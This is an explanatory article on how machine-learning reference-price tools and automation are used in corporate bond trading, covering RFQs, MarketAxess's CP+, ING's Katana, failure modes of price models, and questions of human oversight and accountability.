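# AI decision support and automated trading in the bond market: oversight, explanation and accountability

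## What a bond trader decides, and what it means to support or replace that decision

Artificial intelligence has two main uses in bond trading. In decision support, a tool gives a person information or a suggestion, and the person decides. In automation, a system makes and carries out the decision within rules that people set beforehand, and no person approves each case. Both often start from the same computed estimate of what a bond would sell for now, but they differ in the steps between that estimate and a finished trade. To understand a person's role in those steps, one needs to know a little about how bonds trade. Most bonds have no up-to-date public price, and much of a trader's work is making up for the missing price.

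### Bonds, yields and duration

A corporate bond is a loan to a company that the lender can sell to someone else. The SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, compares it to an IOU. The company promises to pay interest, called the coupon, and in most cases to repay the amount it borrowed, called the face value, when the bond matures. Traders usually quote the price as a percentage of face value, so 99.00 means $990 for a bond with a face value of $1,000.

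Most corporate bonds pay a fixed coupon, so their prices adjust when market interest rates change. A buyer who pays less for the same coupons earns a higher yield, which is the annual return from holding the bond until it matures. The SEC bulletin gives the example of a ten-year bond with a 4 percent coupon, which yields 4.00 percent at a price of 100, 5.31 percent at 90, and 2.84 percent at 110.

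Duration measures how strongly a bond's price reacts to changes in interest rates. *Brush Up on Bonds*, from the US broker regulator FINRA, says that for each percentage point that rates rise, the price falls by roughly the duration number in percent, so a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10 percent. This rule is approximate because price and yield don't move in fixed proportion. In the SEC figures, a ten-point fall in price corresponds to a rise in yield of 1.31 percentage points, while a ten-point gain corresponds to a fall of only 1.16. The difference hardly matters for the small moves of an ordinary trading day.

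The running example is an invented order in which a client wants to sell $2 million face value of a corporate bond that last traded three days ago at 99.00. At that price the bonds are worth $1.98 million. The bond has a duration of 6, so each rise in yield of one basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point) lowers its price by about 0.06 percent, or roughly $1,190 on the whole order. If yields have risen by ten basis points since that trade, the last price overstates the order's value by nearly $12,000.

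### Why most corporate bonds trade through dealers

Stock exchanges collect buy and sell orders in one place where every investor can see them. Most corporate bonds trade over the counter instead, in separate deals between two parties. One party is usually a dealer, meaning a bank or trading firm that buys bonds from clients and sells them to clients at prices it quotes. The clients, known as the buy side, are asset managers, pension funds, insurers and other investors.

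Hollingsworth and Liner (2015), in *The Bond Market*, attribute the arrangement to the number of bonds, the size of the trades and how seldom most bonds trade. Kolchin and McPartland (2023), in *Understanding Fixed-Income Markets in 2023*, count 66,000 US corporate bonds available to trade, against about 4,500 listed stocks. An investor in Ford, for example, has to choose among more than 200 bonds but only one listed stock. Since many corporate bonds go months without a trade, a central list of live orders for all of them would be mostly empty.

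That explanation is sound but incomplete, because a dealer market is not the only arrangement that has worked for corporate bonds. *Riskless Principal Trades in Corporate Bond Markets*, a paper hosted by the SEC, describes bonds as having traded almost exclusively over the counter. But in *The Microstructure of the Bond Market in the 20th Century*, Biais and Green (2007) used New York Stock Exchange archives to show that corporate bonds traded actively there until the mid-1940s. In the 1930s, the exchange's bond volume was between a fifth and a third of its stock volume. Trading moved to dealers as large institutions, which bargain better than small investors, came to dominate bond ownership. Small investors paid no more to trade corporate bonds in the 1940s than they did in 2007.

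Anyone pricing a bond therefore has little current information. US dealers report their trades to a FINRA system called TRACE, which publishes the prices with a slight delay. An investor can use it to look up what a bond last sold for, but not what any dealer would pay for it now.

A dealer makes its money from the gap between the bid, the price at which it buys, and the ask, the higher price at which it sells. Hollingsworth and Liner describe this gap as payment for the risk that the bonds in the dealer's inventory will lose value before it finds a buyer.

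### One request for quote

Investors used to telephone several dealers in turn and take the best price. Many now send a request for quote (RFQ), an electronic message that asks one or more dealers for a price on a bond. Kargar, Lester and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of the Corporate Bond Market*, report that the electronic share of trading in higher-rated US corporate bonds grew from about 20 percent in 2015 to about 50 percent in 2025, while large blocks and lower-rated bonds still trade mostly by voice. Barnes, in *The need to negotiate a consensus price*, reports that the RFQ was still the main way buy-side traders traded corporate bonds electronically in the spring of 2026. Electronic trading is not necessarily automated, because the people at both ends of an RFQ may still make every decision.

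For the $2 million order, the client's trader picks which dealers to ask for bids. On the European platforms that *The behavior of dealers and clients on the European corporate bond market* (2015) models, a client can ask up to six. Each dealer either bids or lets the request pass. Because the client is selling, the highest bid wins, and each extra cent per 100 of face value brings the client $200. The client can also turn down every bid and keep the bonds.

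The winning dealer buys the bonds onto its own books and loses money if their price then falls. A dealer can avoid this risk by finding a buyer first and passing the bonds straight on, and dealers do this more when markets are under stress. Kargar and colleagues describe how, in March 2020, trades became much more expensive when dealers took the bonds onto their own books, and business shifted towards matching sellers with buyers.

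### Five decisions inside one trade

A person or a system has to decide at least five things before and during this trade: what the bond is worth, what price to quote, whether to trade, how much to trade, and when to stop. The investor's trader and the dealer's trader each face a different version of these decisions.

The bond's worth comes first because the other decisions depend on it. Traders speak of a reference price, an estimate of the price at which a bond would trade now. Nobody is obliged to trade at it. According to *Capital markets*, a 2019 Euromoney article, no bond has a single price at any moment. Dealers quote closer to the middle of the market for a regular institutional lot of $2 million than for blocks above $5 million or small lots of $150,000, and they treat important clients better than others.

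A dealer with a perfect estimate would therefore still have to choose its quote. Barzykin and Ciceri (2026), in *Bond Market Making with a Hit-Ratio Target*, work out that choice mathematically. Both work at the bank HSBC. Their dealer knows the mid-price, halfway between bid and ask, and decides how far below it to bid. A wider gap earns more on each trade and wins fewer of them. For a single bond and one group of clients, their simplified solution comes to:

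bid = mid − [ s + (A/c)(q + z/2) − h/c ]

Here s is the gap that would earn the most if holding bonds carried no risk. The middle term adjusts for inventory, where q is the amount of the bond the dealer already owns and z is the size of the request. The factor A grows with the bond's volatility and the dealer's dislike of risk, and it shrinks when requests arrive more often, because the dealer can then resell the bond sooner. The last term, h, reflects the hit ratio, which is the share of requests the dealer wins. When the dealer is winning less than it wants to, h is positive and raises the bid. The number c depends on how the chance of winning changes with the price.

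In the running example, with invented figures, a dealer might start with a bid 10 cents below the mid-price, lower it by 8 cents because it already holds plenty of the bond, and raise it by 3 cents because it has been losing this client's business. The final bid is 15 cents below the mid-price, or $3,000 less on the order. A rival that has sold the bond short and needs to buy it back could bid above the same mid-price, without either dealer having misjudged what the bond is worth.

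A trader also decides whether to trade at all, and inventory affects that decision too. Kargar and colleagues cite evidence that a dealer with a large holding of a bond is less likely to answer a client who wants to sell more of it, and bids lower when it does answer. Clients also decline to trade. NBER's *Network Relationships and Corporate Bond Trading* (2024), a digest from a US economic research organisation, summarises a study of requests on the trading platform MarketAxess between 2017 and 2021. About 30 percent of requests ended without a trade. Among customers who made the same request twice within several days, 61 percent got a better offer the second time. That figure excludes customers who gave up after one attempt, so it probably overstates the benefit of waiting, but it does show that turning down a fair price can be sensible.

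The same study shows that investors choose the size of each inquiry. A client with 1,500 bonds to sell might ask about 300, then 500, then 700 over several days. The client in the running example could likewise offer $500,000 first and see what bids come in.

Splitting an order this way means that someone has to decide, after a poor first bid, whether to send out the rest. Dealers face the larger decision of whether to keep trading at all. Hollingsworth and Liner point out that bond dealers may leave the market whenever they like, and that trading in mortgage-backed bonds dried up very quickly in the financial crisis once they did.

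### Support and automation, one decision at a time

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide such a task into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying that decision out. Each function can be fully manual, fully automatic, or anything in between, and the level can differ between functions in the same system. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives an example in which software automatically completes an action that the user chose, then only suggests what the resulting data might mean.

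On a dealer's desk the five decisions could divide as follows.

| Decision | With decision support | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| What the bond is worth | The trader sees an estimate and adjusts it | The estimate goes straight into the quote |
| What price to quote | The trader sends or changes a proposed bid | The system sends the bid |
| Whether to trade | The trader sees a warning and decides whether to answer | Preset rules select the requests that get an answer |
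| In what size | The trader sees how much room the inventory limit leaves | The system accepts any size up to a preset limit |
| When to stop | The trader gets an alert and withdraws the quotes | The system withdraws the quotes when losses reach a preset figure |

A desk can choose a different column in every row, so the phrase "human in the loop" carries little information by itself. Two dealers could both use it truthfully. At one, a trader approves every bid, but software has already filtered the requests, and the trader never learns which ones it dropped. At the other, software prices and sends every bid, within limits a trader sets each morning on how much of each bond it may buy. If the $2 million order turns out badly, the trader who approves bids had a chance to refuse that price, but the trader who sets the limits did not know the order existed.

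A trader's approval can also mean less than it appears to. Barnes, in *AI is giving credit traders extra digits*, describes systems that decide how to send an order to market, for instance by RFQ or directly to a single dealer. The trader can approve the result or object to it, but someone who checks one proposed route has considered fewer alternatives than someone who had to choose a route from scratch.

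Whether something counts as automation depends on how much of the task one considers. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines it as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. By that definition, a pricing tool automates the estimate, but the trade as a whole is still decision support as long as a trader chooses the bid. The narrower sense, in which no person approves each case, suits trading better, provided one always states which decision is being automated.

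### Oversight, explainability and accountability

Oversight means that a person watches what a system does and can step in. Stepping in includes stopping the system and overriding its proposals, which means changing or rejecting them. Oversight can take place before each trade, while the system runs, or afterwards through a review of finished trades. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which examines where autonomous systems need human decisions, adds that oversight requirements work only if the overseer actually has the information and powers they presuppose. A supervisor who receives a list of trades at the end of the day can question the $2 million purchase but cannot prevent it.

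Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a model gave a particular output. If a tool's estimate for the bond drops by 20 cents, the trader may want to know whether another bond from the same company has just sold cheaply or the tool has used a faulty price. Ken Jacobs, then chief executive of the investment bank Lazard, told Euromoney that many trading decisions in financial markets were probably based on factors unknown to the people using the algorithms.

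Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. Being accountable for an outcome is different from causing it. Suppose a data feed repeats the old price of 99.00 as if it were new, and the dealer's system bids too much for the client's bonds. The feed caused the loss, but it can't explain a decision or bear the consequences. The head of the trading desk, who approved the system but never saw the order, is accountable because they can be made to explain why nothing checked the age of the price, and can lose a bonus over it.

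Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce. The desk head's bad day may not create any, because overpaying for a bond is usually lawful. But if the dealer agreed to buy at its quoted price and then refused to pay, the client could sue, and the firm might owe damages even if no employee had been careless.

Automation can reduce people's control over decisions without reducing their accountability for them. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a study of shared control between people and machines, warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors when society still holds them responsible for the results. A trader who used to set every bid by hand and now watches a system send hundreds may have to answer for all of them, including those sent while she was looking at something else.

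## How an AI tool estimates a bond's price

A trader or system deciding what to bid for the client's bonds usually starts from a reference price. Several companies now compute reference prices with machine learning, a branch of AI in which a program finds patterns in past examples instead of following human-written rules. The main example here is CP+, short for Composite+, from the trading platform MarketAxess. According to Markets Media, MarketAxess launched it in May 2017 after 18 months of experiments. Tradeweb, a rival platform, has a tool called Ai-Price, and the data company SOLVE has SOLVE Px. All three refine an estimate that a trader can make by hand.

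### The estimate by hand

The client's bond last traded at 99.00, three days ago. Suppose that yields on comparable bonds, meaning bonds from similar companies with similar ratings and maturities, have risen by 10 basis points since then. The bond's duration of 6 converts that rise into a change in price:

change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield × last price = −6 × 0.0010 × 99.00 ≈ −0.59

Subtracting 0.59 from 99.00 gives 98.41, or about 98.40. Duration leaves out the curve in the relation between price and yield, but including it would change the answer by less than a cent.

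The larger errors come from what the calculation takes for granted. It treats 99.00 as the middle of the market three days ago. If that trade was a client buying at a dealer's ask, the middle was lower, perhaps 98.88, and today's estimate is 12 cents too high. The calculation also assumes that this bond's yield rose exactly as much as the yields on comparable bonds. A more careful version appears in *Quality-Adjusted Hit-Ratio Targeting in Corporate Bond Market Making* (2026), which models the mid-prices of a set of bonds as:

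dS = μ dt + B dF + dε

Here dS is the change in the bonds' prices over a short time dt, and μ is a steady drift. F stands for the factors that all the bonds share, such as interest rates and the general price of credit risk, and B holds each bond's sensitivity to them. The last term, ε, covers whatever affects one bond alone. The hand calculation gives the bond the same sensitivity as its peers and sets ε to zero.

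Suppose that 6 of the 10 basis points came from Treasury yields and 4 from credit spreads, the extra yield that investors demand for lending to companies. If this company's spread tends to move 1.5 times as much as its peers' spreads, its yield has risen by 12 basis points and the estimate falls to 98.29, which is about $2,400 less on the order. A trader who follows the company closely may know this sensitivity from experience. Machine learning can estimate such sensitivities for thousands of bonds at once, along with part of the movement specific to each bond.

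### What goes into the model

CP+ combines public trade reports from TRACE, prices from Trax (a MarketAxess service that processes trades in Europe and Asia) and data from MarketAxess's own trading platform. The platform data matter most for bonds that seldom trade. In The DESK's *MarketAxess*, an interview with two of the company's managers, research head Julien Alexandre explains that the model uses every dealer response to an RFQ, whether or not the bond traded. These responses provide more than 300,000 firm prices a day, meaning prices at which a dealer has offered to trade.

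If five dealers bid for the client's bonds and the client rejects every bid, TRACE has nothing to publish, but CP+ gains five new prices. Even when a trade follows, the losing bids help show how closely the dealers agreed. The model also uses dealer runs, the price lists that dealers send to clients. Runs are weaker evidence because a dealer can usually refuse to trade at a listed price.

Some other inputs describe the market as a whole, such as the indices of credit default swaps that Euromoney mentions. These swaps are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The indices trade all day, so they can reflect a change in the price of credit risk while the client's bond is not trading. The bond's own characteristics, such as its maturity, coupon and rating, let the model relate it to other bonds. A small public example is *Machine Learning for Better Models for Predicting Bond Prices*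 (Ganguli and Dunnmon, 2017), a Stanford course project that predicted trade prices from a dataset of 762,678 records with 61 attributes each, including details of the ten previous trades.

Much of the work is cleaning these data. David Krein, then MarketAxess's head of research, complained in WatersTechnology's *AFTAs 2018* of stale, incomplete and scattered information. The company had to consolidate it before applying machine learning.

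SOLVE's private data consists of quotes, which the trade publication A-Team Insight describes as more than 20 million bids and offers from market participants. SOLVE says these quotes make its model over 34 percent more accurate than models without them. The figure is the vendor's own, but it fits the reasoning behind CP+ that quotes are the next best evidence when trades are scarce.

### Training on the next trade

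Developers train a pricing model on past trades. Nobody can observe what a bond is truly worth, so they treat the price of each trade as the right answer. They give the model the information that was available just before the trade, have it estimate a price, and measure the gap between the estimate and the trade price. They must exclude anything that became known later, or the model will do well in tests and badly in use.

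MarketAxess calibrates CP+ to trades between dealers and clients, according to WatersTechnology's *IMD & IRD Awards 2023*. Markets Media's *MarketAxess aims to overhaul ETF analytics* describes the output as an indication of where a bond might trade next. This is narrower than the bond's fundamental value, which is what its future payments are worth given the chance that the company defaults. The two can differ even in calm markets. FINRA's *TRACE Independent Academic Studies* lists a 2008 paper that modelled why bonds trade away from their expected value, because dealers run a risk by holding inventory and investors find it costly to search for a better price. A model that learns from trades therefore learns these effects too, which is an advantage for a client who wants to know what a sale will bring today.

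Alexandre says in WatersTechnology's *BST Awards 2020* (2020) that CP+ uses gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of questions, such as whether the client is selling and whether the order exceeds $1 million. It then gives every example in the same final group the same prediction. One small tree is crude. Gradient boosting builds each new tree to predict the errors that the earlier trees left behind:

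new estimate = old estimate + ν × (the new tree's prediction of the remaining error)

The number ν, between 0 and 1, keeps any single tree from having too much influence.

For the client's order, the model starts from the estimate of 98.40 (the figures are again invented). Suppose that in the training data, sales of more than $1 million in bonds that had not traded for days were priced, on average, 20 cents below the hand-made estimate. The first tree puts the order in that group and predicts an error of −0.20. With ν at 0.5, the model adds half of that error to the estimate and gets 98.30.

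Trades in this group are still 10 cents below the model's estimate on average. The second tree splits them by whether dealers had recently cut their bids for the same company's other bonds. The remaining error is −0.16 where dealers had cut their bids and −0.04 where they had not. Dealers have not cut their bids for this company, so the model adds half of −0.04 to its estimate, which brings it to 98.28. A real model uses a smaller ν and often hundreds of trees.

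The resulting 98.28 is an estimate of what a seller of this amount would receive, while 98.40 remains the estimate for the middle of the market. The difference comes from the size of the order, whether the client is buying or selling, and the days since the last trade, none of which are in the duration formula.

Trees also handle effects that depend on each other. A $2 million order may hardly move the price of a bond that trades every few minutes, yet cost the seller 20 cents in one that has not traded since Monday. A formula that deducts a fixed amount per million dollars misprices at least one of these trades. A tree can first split trades by how recently the bond last traded, then split by order size within each group.

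Academic work gives this choice of method some support. *Predicting Corporate Bond Illiquidity via Machine Learning* (Cabrol, Drobetz and colleagues, 2024) found that boosted trees did particularly well at predicting how hard US corporate bonds would be to trade, although a bond's past illiquidity was the best single predictor. *Glass Box Machine Learning and Corporate Bond Returns* (Bell, Kakhbod and colleagues, 2024) found nonlinear effects and interactions in bond returns, with stronger sensitivities for bonds from small firms and bonds with long maturities. Neither study predicts the next trade price, so they provide little evidence of how accurate any vendor's tool is.

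Sparse data remains a problem for machine learning, but a model needs few trades in the client's bond if it has been trained on thousands of trades in similar ones. *Electronic trading support product of the year*, an award article about CP+, explains that the algorithm uses less predictive inputs when the closest signals are missing. The estimate then depends heavily on which bonds count as similar.

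Language models can help choose comparable bonds. *NLP-Driven Proxy Retrieval for Illiquid Bond Pricing* describes a system that writes a short profile of an illiquid bond from web data and matches it with bonds that trade more often. The system succeeded on 71.4 percent of queries and worked about nine times faster than a person. Because it failed on the rest, someone still has to check the matches.

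### A bid, an ask and a measure of confidence

CP+ gives a price for each side of the market. In the example, it might show a bid of 98.28 and an ask of 98.52, with a midpoint of 98.40. *Pre- and post-trade TCA*, an article that MarketAxess paid for, treats the gap as the expected cost of a round trip (a purchase followed by a sale). The 24-cent gap comes to $4,800 on $2 million. The client is only selling, so its expected cost, measured from the midpoint, is half that.

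The same article describes two variants of CP+. CP+ Inquiry is for investors who ask for prices, and adjusts the expected cost to the size of the order. CP+ Responder helps those who answer such requests win their target share of trades. Two people who consult CP+ about the same bond can therefore properly see different numbers.

The gap between bid and ask can change quickly. In *Recent volatility highlights tech's vital role in fixed income pricing*, also paid for by MarketAxess, Alexandre reports that CP+ showed the gap for US investment-grade bonds (those with higher credit ratings) widening by 50 percent in two business days in August 2024. In March 2023, when several regional banks were in trouble, it almost doubled within a week. If the 24-cent gap in the example grew by half while the middle stayed at 98.40, the bid would drop to 98.22 and the client would expect $1,200 less, even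 though the estimate of the bond's worth had not changed.

MarketAxess says that CP+ now produces over 50 million price updates a day for more than 350,000 bonds, updating some of them as often as every 15 seconds. The two totals, both given by The DESK, average about 140 updates per bond per day, or one every four minutes or so in a ten-hour day, so many bonds update far less often than the fastest ones. Tradeweb took a similar approach with Ai-Price, which at launch covered more than 19,000 corporate bonds and updated every 30 seconds, according to Markets Media's *Building Better Prices*. SOLVE Px offers both real-time and hourly prices.

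A trader also needs to know how far to trust a particular estimate, because 98.40 could come from six dealer bids in the past hour or from a rough comparison with bonds in the same industry. Some tools therefore add a measure of confidence. The patent *Systems and methods related to bond valuation* describes a system that calculates a confidence interval about as often as it calculates the price. A range of 98.30 to 98.50 would support a firm bid near the estimate, but a range of 97.40 to 99.40 would be a reason to phone someone first. Developers can produce such a range by training more models to predict unusually low and high outcomes, or by training one to predict the size of the first model's errors.

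SOLVE reduces the uncertainty in its price estimates to a score from 1 to 10, with colours for low, medium and high confidence, according to A-Team Insight's *SOLVE Launches AI-Powered Confidence Score for Corporate Bond Pricing*. The bid, mid and offer each get their own score, which SOLVE's *AI-Driven Confidence in Corporate Bond Pricing* (2026) presents as a guide to how reliable that price is likely to be. The score doesn't give the error in cents, so a trader who sees a 7 still needs to know how far off prices with that score usually are for similar bonds.

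MarketAxess also publishes a score from 1 to 10 for a bond's liquidity, or how easily a trader can expect to buy or sell it. This score is easy to mistake for a measure of how reliable the bond's price is. Liquid bonds often do have reliable prices, but just after an issuer announces a surprise loss, many people may want to trade its bonds and disagree about the price.

### How close the estimates come

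SOLVE reports a mean absolute error of less than 8 cents per $100 of face value for investment-grade bonds and less than 15 cents for high-yield bonds, which have lower ratings. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the estimated price and the actual trade price. An error of 8 cents per $100 comes to $1,600 on the client's order.

The company calculated these averages from 6 million past trades. Frequently traded bonds account for more of these trades and are the easiest to price, so the typical error for a bond that hasn't traded for three days may be much larger than the average. A bond that didn't trade at all during the test isn't included in the averages, even though its owner may have relied on the estimate every day.

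MarketAxess often calls CP+ unbiased, which means that its estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. Unbiased estimates can still be inaccurate. A model that was 50 cents too high on half of all trades and 50 cents too low on the other half would be unbiased but of little use to the client.

*Illiquidity Meets Intelligence* (Jacobsen, Venkataraman and Xu, 2025), by three finance professors at Southern Methodist University in Texas, provides evidence from outside the company. It compares CP+ prices with corporate bond transactions. The university's business school, SMU Cox, describes the work in *Can AI-Driven Techniques Improve Opaque Bond Market Pricing?*. Between 2017 and 2023, 60 percent of corporate bonds did not trade in institutional size on a given day, and 27 percent did not trade for an entire week. The client's bond, which has not traded for three days, is therefore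 quite ordinary.

The study concerns price discovery, the process by which new information about a bond's value gets into its price. In a market with constant trading, this happens through the trades themselves. The professors examined whether CP+ contributes to price discovery in the long gaps between trades. They tested whether the CP+ price at a given moment was more informative about later trade prices than the last trade was. In the running example, the last trade was at 99.00 and the model's estimate is about 98.40. If the bond next trades at 98.30, the model was closer. Over the whole sample, CP+ was more informative than the last trade.

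Beating the last trade is a modest standard, because the hand calculation would often beat it too when yields have moved. The professors' regressions relating changes in CP+ to other data are more revealing. Part of each change reflected market-wide movements in bonds, shares and options, much of which a trader could follow on a screen. Another part reflected non-public information about the particular bond from the RFQ process. A duration formula doesn't include that information, and an investor who relies on TRACE can't see it.

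Jacobsen and colleagues also found that the contribution of CP+ to price discovery follows a bell-shaped curve as liquidity rises, peaking at medium liquidity. This is probably because a heavily traded bond already has a recent price, while a bond that few people ask about gives the model little data. This limits the case for such tools, since they help less with the least liquid bonds, whose owners have the fewest other prices to consult.

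### How the estimate fails

A tool that recalculates its estimate every 15 seconds may do so all afternoon without receiving any new information about the client's bond. The time stamp shows only when the estimate was calculated, so a recent estimate may be based on old data. A faulty feed that repeats the old 99.00 price as new does more harm, because the model then moves its estimate back up towards that price. Developers can filter out prices that look out of line, but prices that reflect genuine news also look out of line at first, so a stricter filter makes the model slower to react to real changes.

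The training target causes a different kind of error in a fire sale, when investors must sell at once and accept prices below fundamental value. In the study of CP+, the model tracked efficient prices well at the onset of Covid but less well during fire sales. Its estimate moved quickly in the direction of each reported trade, which is useful when the trade carries lasting information but harmful when the price is about to recover. In SMU Cox's account, Xu explains that CP+ takes longer to return to fundamentals because its designers built it to predict the next trade.

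Suppose a fund that must repay its investors sells the same bond at 96.50, while the bond's fundamental value is still 98.40. CP+ might drop to 96.80. If another fund is forced to sell at 96.60 an hour later, the model has predicted the next trade well. But the client, who is under no pressure to sell, could lose $32,000 by accepting 96.80 as the bond's value and selling at that price. The software has not malfunctioned, so comparing its estimates with later trades would not reveal the problem.

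Xu expects future models to offer two reference prices, one for the next likely trade and one for fundamental value in stressed markets. The second would be harder to build because trade data don't record fundamental value. Developers might train it on prices from several weeks later, after the forced selling had ended, but other news would also have affected those prices by then.

Some information never reaches the model. Institutions still negotiate many trades by telephone or chat. Venkataraman points out that these conversations carry important clues about price, but no systematic record of them exists. A trader may have heard that a large holder plans to sell next week, or that two dealers have stopped bidding for the company's debt. Public news can be missing too. If the company announces that it will borrow heavily to buy a competitor, its bonds may lose value immediately, but the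 usual inputs won't show the change until someone quotes or trades. Until then, a confidence score can stay high because it reflects past errors in similar-looking conditions, and the inputs still look normal.

Tree-based models have a related problem in extreme markets. Each final group in a tree predicts an average of past examples, so the model cannot produce a correction larger than those in its training data. Retraining helps once there are examples from the extreme market to train on. Alexandre told WatersTechnology in 2020 that MarketAxess had changed its pricing algorithm based on what it learned from that spring's turmoil.

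The last danger grows with the tool's success. Dealers who answer RFQs can consult CP+ before they quote, and their quotes then become inputs to CP+. If many of them simply copy the estimate, the model receives its own earlier output back and treats it as fresh evidence. A toy calculation shows the effect. Let w be the weight that the model gives to dealers' quotes, and s the share of quotes that copy the last estimate. If all the other evidence is correct, then:

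next error = w × s × present error

If w is 0.8 and half the dealers copy, an error of 40 cents shrinks to 16 cents after one update and to less than half a cent after five. If nine dealers in ten copy, the error is still 29 cents after one update and nearly 8 cents after five. The quotes would also agree closely with one another, so a confidence measure based on agreement would rise while the price was still wrong.

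CP+ is used well beyond the screens of MarketAxess's traders. It feeds the company's automatic execution service and a service called Mid-X, in which buyers and sellers trade anonymously at the CP+ mid-price. Unless the model's data excludes Mid-X trades, the model learns partly from prices it set. S&P Global (2024) announced a partnership that brings CP+ into its own evaluated bond prices, the estimates that funds buy to value their holdings. Asset Servicing Times' *Arcesium integrates additional MarketAxess analytics* reported in October 2026 that the technology company Arcesium was building CP+ into platforms for hedge funds and asset managers.

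Ownership of price data may also become more concentrated. *ICE acquires MarketAxess* (Asset Servicing Times, 2026) reported that Intercontinental Exchange, which already sells its own bond valuations, agreed in July 2026 to buy MarketAxess for $167 a share. The second source an investor uses to check CP+ may itself include CP+ prices.

The evidence that such feedback does harm comes from other markets. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites a review by the European securities regulator of periodic auctions, in which shares trade at intervals instead of continuously. The review found that traders had pegged 99.9 percent of orders in those auctions to reference prices from elsewhere. Aldridge concludes that such venues rely on price discovery in other venues and do not contribute to it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*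 models investors who rely on AI for information about shares. In the model, market efficiency first improves as more investors adopt AI, then declines because their errors increasingly coincide.

Bond dealers have a reason not to copy prices blindly, since the one who wins a trade at a bad price bears the loss. CP+ added information to the market in the years that Jacobsen and colleagues studied, but their data end in 2023, before the S&P partnership and before CP+ reached many of its present users. Whether CP+ still adds information today depends on how many dealers form their own view before they quote. A client who receives five nearly identical bids can't tell whether the dealers reached the price independently or all read it from the same screen.

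## From a suggested price to an automatic trade

A dealer can switch a pricing model from advising a trader to quoting in the trader's place without retraining it. The same price is sent to the client as a binding quote instead of being shown to the trader. The Dutch bank ING already had this switch in mind when it launched a pricing tool called Katana in 2017.

### ING's Katana

ING built Katana to help its own traders answer RFQs. For each request, the trader saw the bank's position in the bond, how the trade would change it, and the bond's price history, as McFarlane reported for The DESK. The screen also showed a suggested price, with a green bar for the algorithm's confidence in it. The trader could use this price or offer a different one, according to Faulkner, in *ING Sharpens ‘Katana’ for AI Bond Pricing Boost*.

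CP+ estimates where a bond will trade next, whereas Katana predicted the price that would win the client's request. The winning price depends on what rival dealers will bid, so ING's data included five years of trades won and lost. Lee writes in *ING moves into provision of technology to the buy side* that the bank also wanted to use its losing quotes and the amount by which each had lost.

ING (2017) announced the first test results from its emerging markets desk in London. Traders priced 90 percent of trades faster, trading costs fell by 25 percent, and traders could offer the best price four times as often. These are the bank's own results, and the announcement gives neither the number of trades nor the method of comparison. McFarlane comes closest to describing the test design, reporting that ING tested the tool in controlled conditions at set times of day and measured the speed, accuracy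 and consistency of the pricing.

Even the length of the test is uncertain. In *ING To Expand AI In Bond Trading* (Basar, 2017), Santiago Braje, then ING's head of credit trading, spoke of two to three months of testing after six months of development. Faulkner reports a six-month trial. Best Practice AI's *ING reduced trading costs by 25% and sped up pricing decisions* quotes a press report that only a "handful" of traders took part.

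The claim that traders offered the best price four times as often also lacks a baseline. They must have offered it on 25 percent of requests or fewer before, since the new rate cannot exceed 100 percent. The claim would fit a rise from 5 to 20 percent or from 20 to 80 percent.

ING later compared traders who used Katana with traders who didn't. Braje told Lee that the tool improved both the hit rate and the trading cost by around 20 percent. He defined trading cost as the gap between ING's price and the second-best quote. If ING bids 98.25 for the client's bonds and the next dealer bids 98.20, ING has paid 5 cents more than the next dealer would have, or $1,000 on the order. A trader who just bids higher will win more often but at a greater cost, so improvement on both measures suggests that Katana's users predicted their rivals' bids better.

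A 20 percent better hit rate is a much smaller improvement than offering the best price four times as often, and it is more believable. It may also partly reflect who used the tool. If the traders who used it most were already better, or handled easier bonds, they would have had higher hit rates without it. Neither measure shows whether the bonds were worth what ING paid.

Braje told McFarlane that the algorithms alone were less accurate than the traders, but that traders with the tool did better than those without it. That was a good argument for decision support in 2017, but it depended on how good the algorithms were at the time. McFarlane reports that ING's eventual aim was to deliver prices to clients. The press report that Best Practice AI quotes raises the possibility that Katana would quote prices directly to clients instead of advising traders.

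ING later planned to extend Katana to about 100 traders, and worked with PGGM, a Dutch pension administrator, to build a second version for asset managers that searched for pairs of bonds whose prices had moved unusually far apart. Barnes reports in *ING spins out AI bond tool for commercial buy-side use* that this version became the main product of a separate company, Katana Labs, in 2019, and that the company raised £3 million, half of it from ING's venture arm. The product presented trading ideas but had no link to execution, although Braje told Markets Media that he planned to add one. Katana Labs closed on 31 January 2022, according to FinTech Futures' *ING spin-out fintech Katana Labs shuts down*. By then it was selling a different product from the one ING had tested, so its closure is poor evidence about the original pricing tool.

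### Ten levels of automation

Besides dividing a task into the four functions described earlier, Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale for how a person and a computer share a decision. Sheridan and William Verplank devised the scale in 1978.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
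| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

Katana's suggested price was at level 4. For a trading desk, the largest change comes between levels 5 and 6, when a bid no longer requires the trader to act and goes out unless the trader stops it.

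### One order in four settings

Suppose the dealer's model puts the middle of the market for the client's bond at 98.40, and the dealer's bid comes to 98.25. Half an hour ago, a rating agency downgraded the company, meaning that it lowered its rating of the company's ability to repay. Nobody at the dealer has noticed, and nobody has quoted or traded the bond since, so the estimate has not moved. The bond is now worth 96.00. If the client accepts the bid, the dealer loses:

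(98.25 − 96.00) / 100 × $2,000,000 = $45,000

A dealer that normally earns 15 cents per $100, or $3,000, on such an order needs 15 good trades to make up for this one.

The mistaken bid will probably win, because dealers who have read the news will bid below 96.00. Aldridge describes dealers' fear of this outcome, known as the winner's curse. A dealer who wins a request that the client also sent to many others has reason to suspect that its price was wrong.

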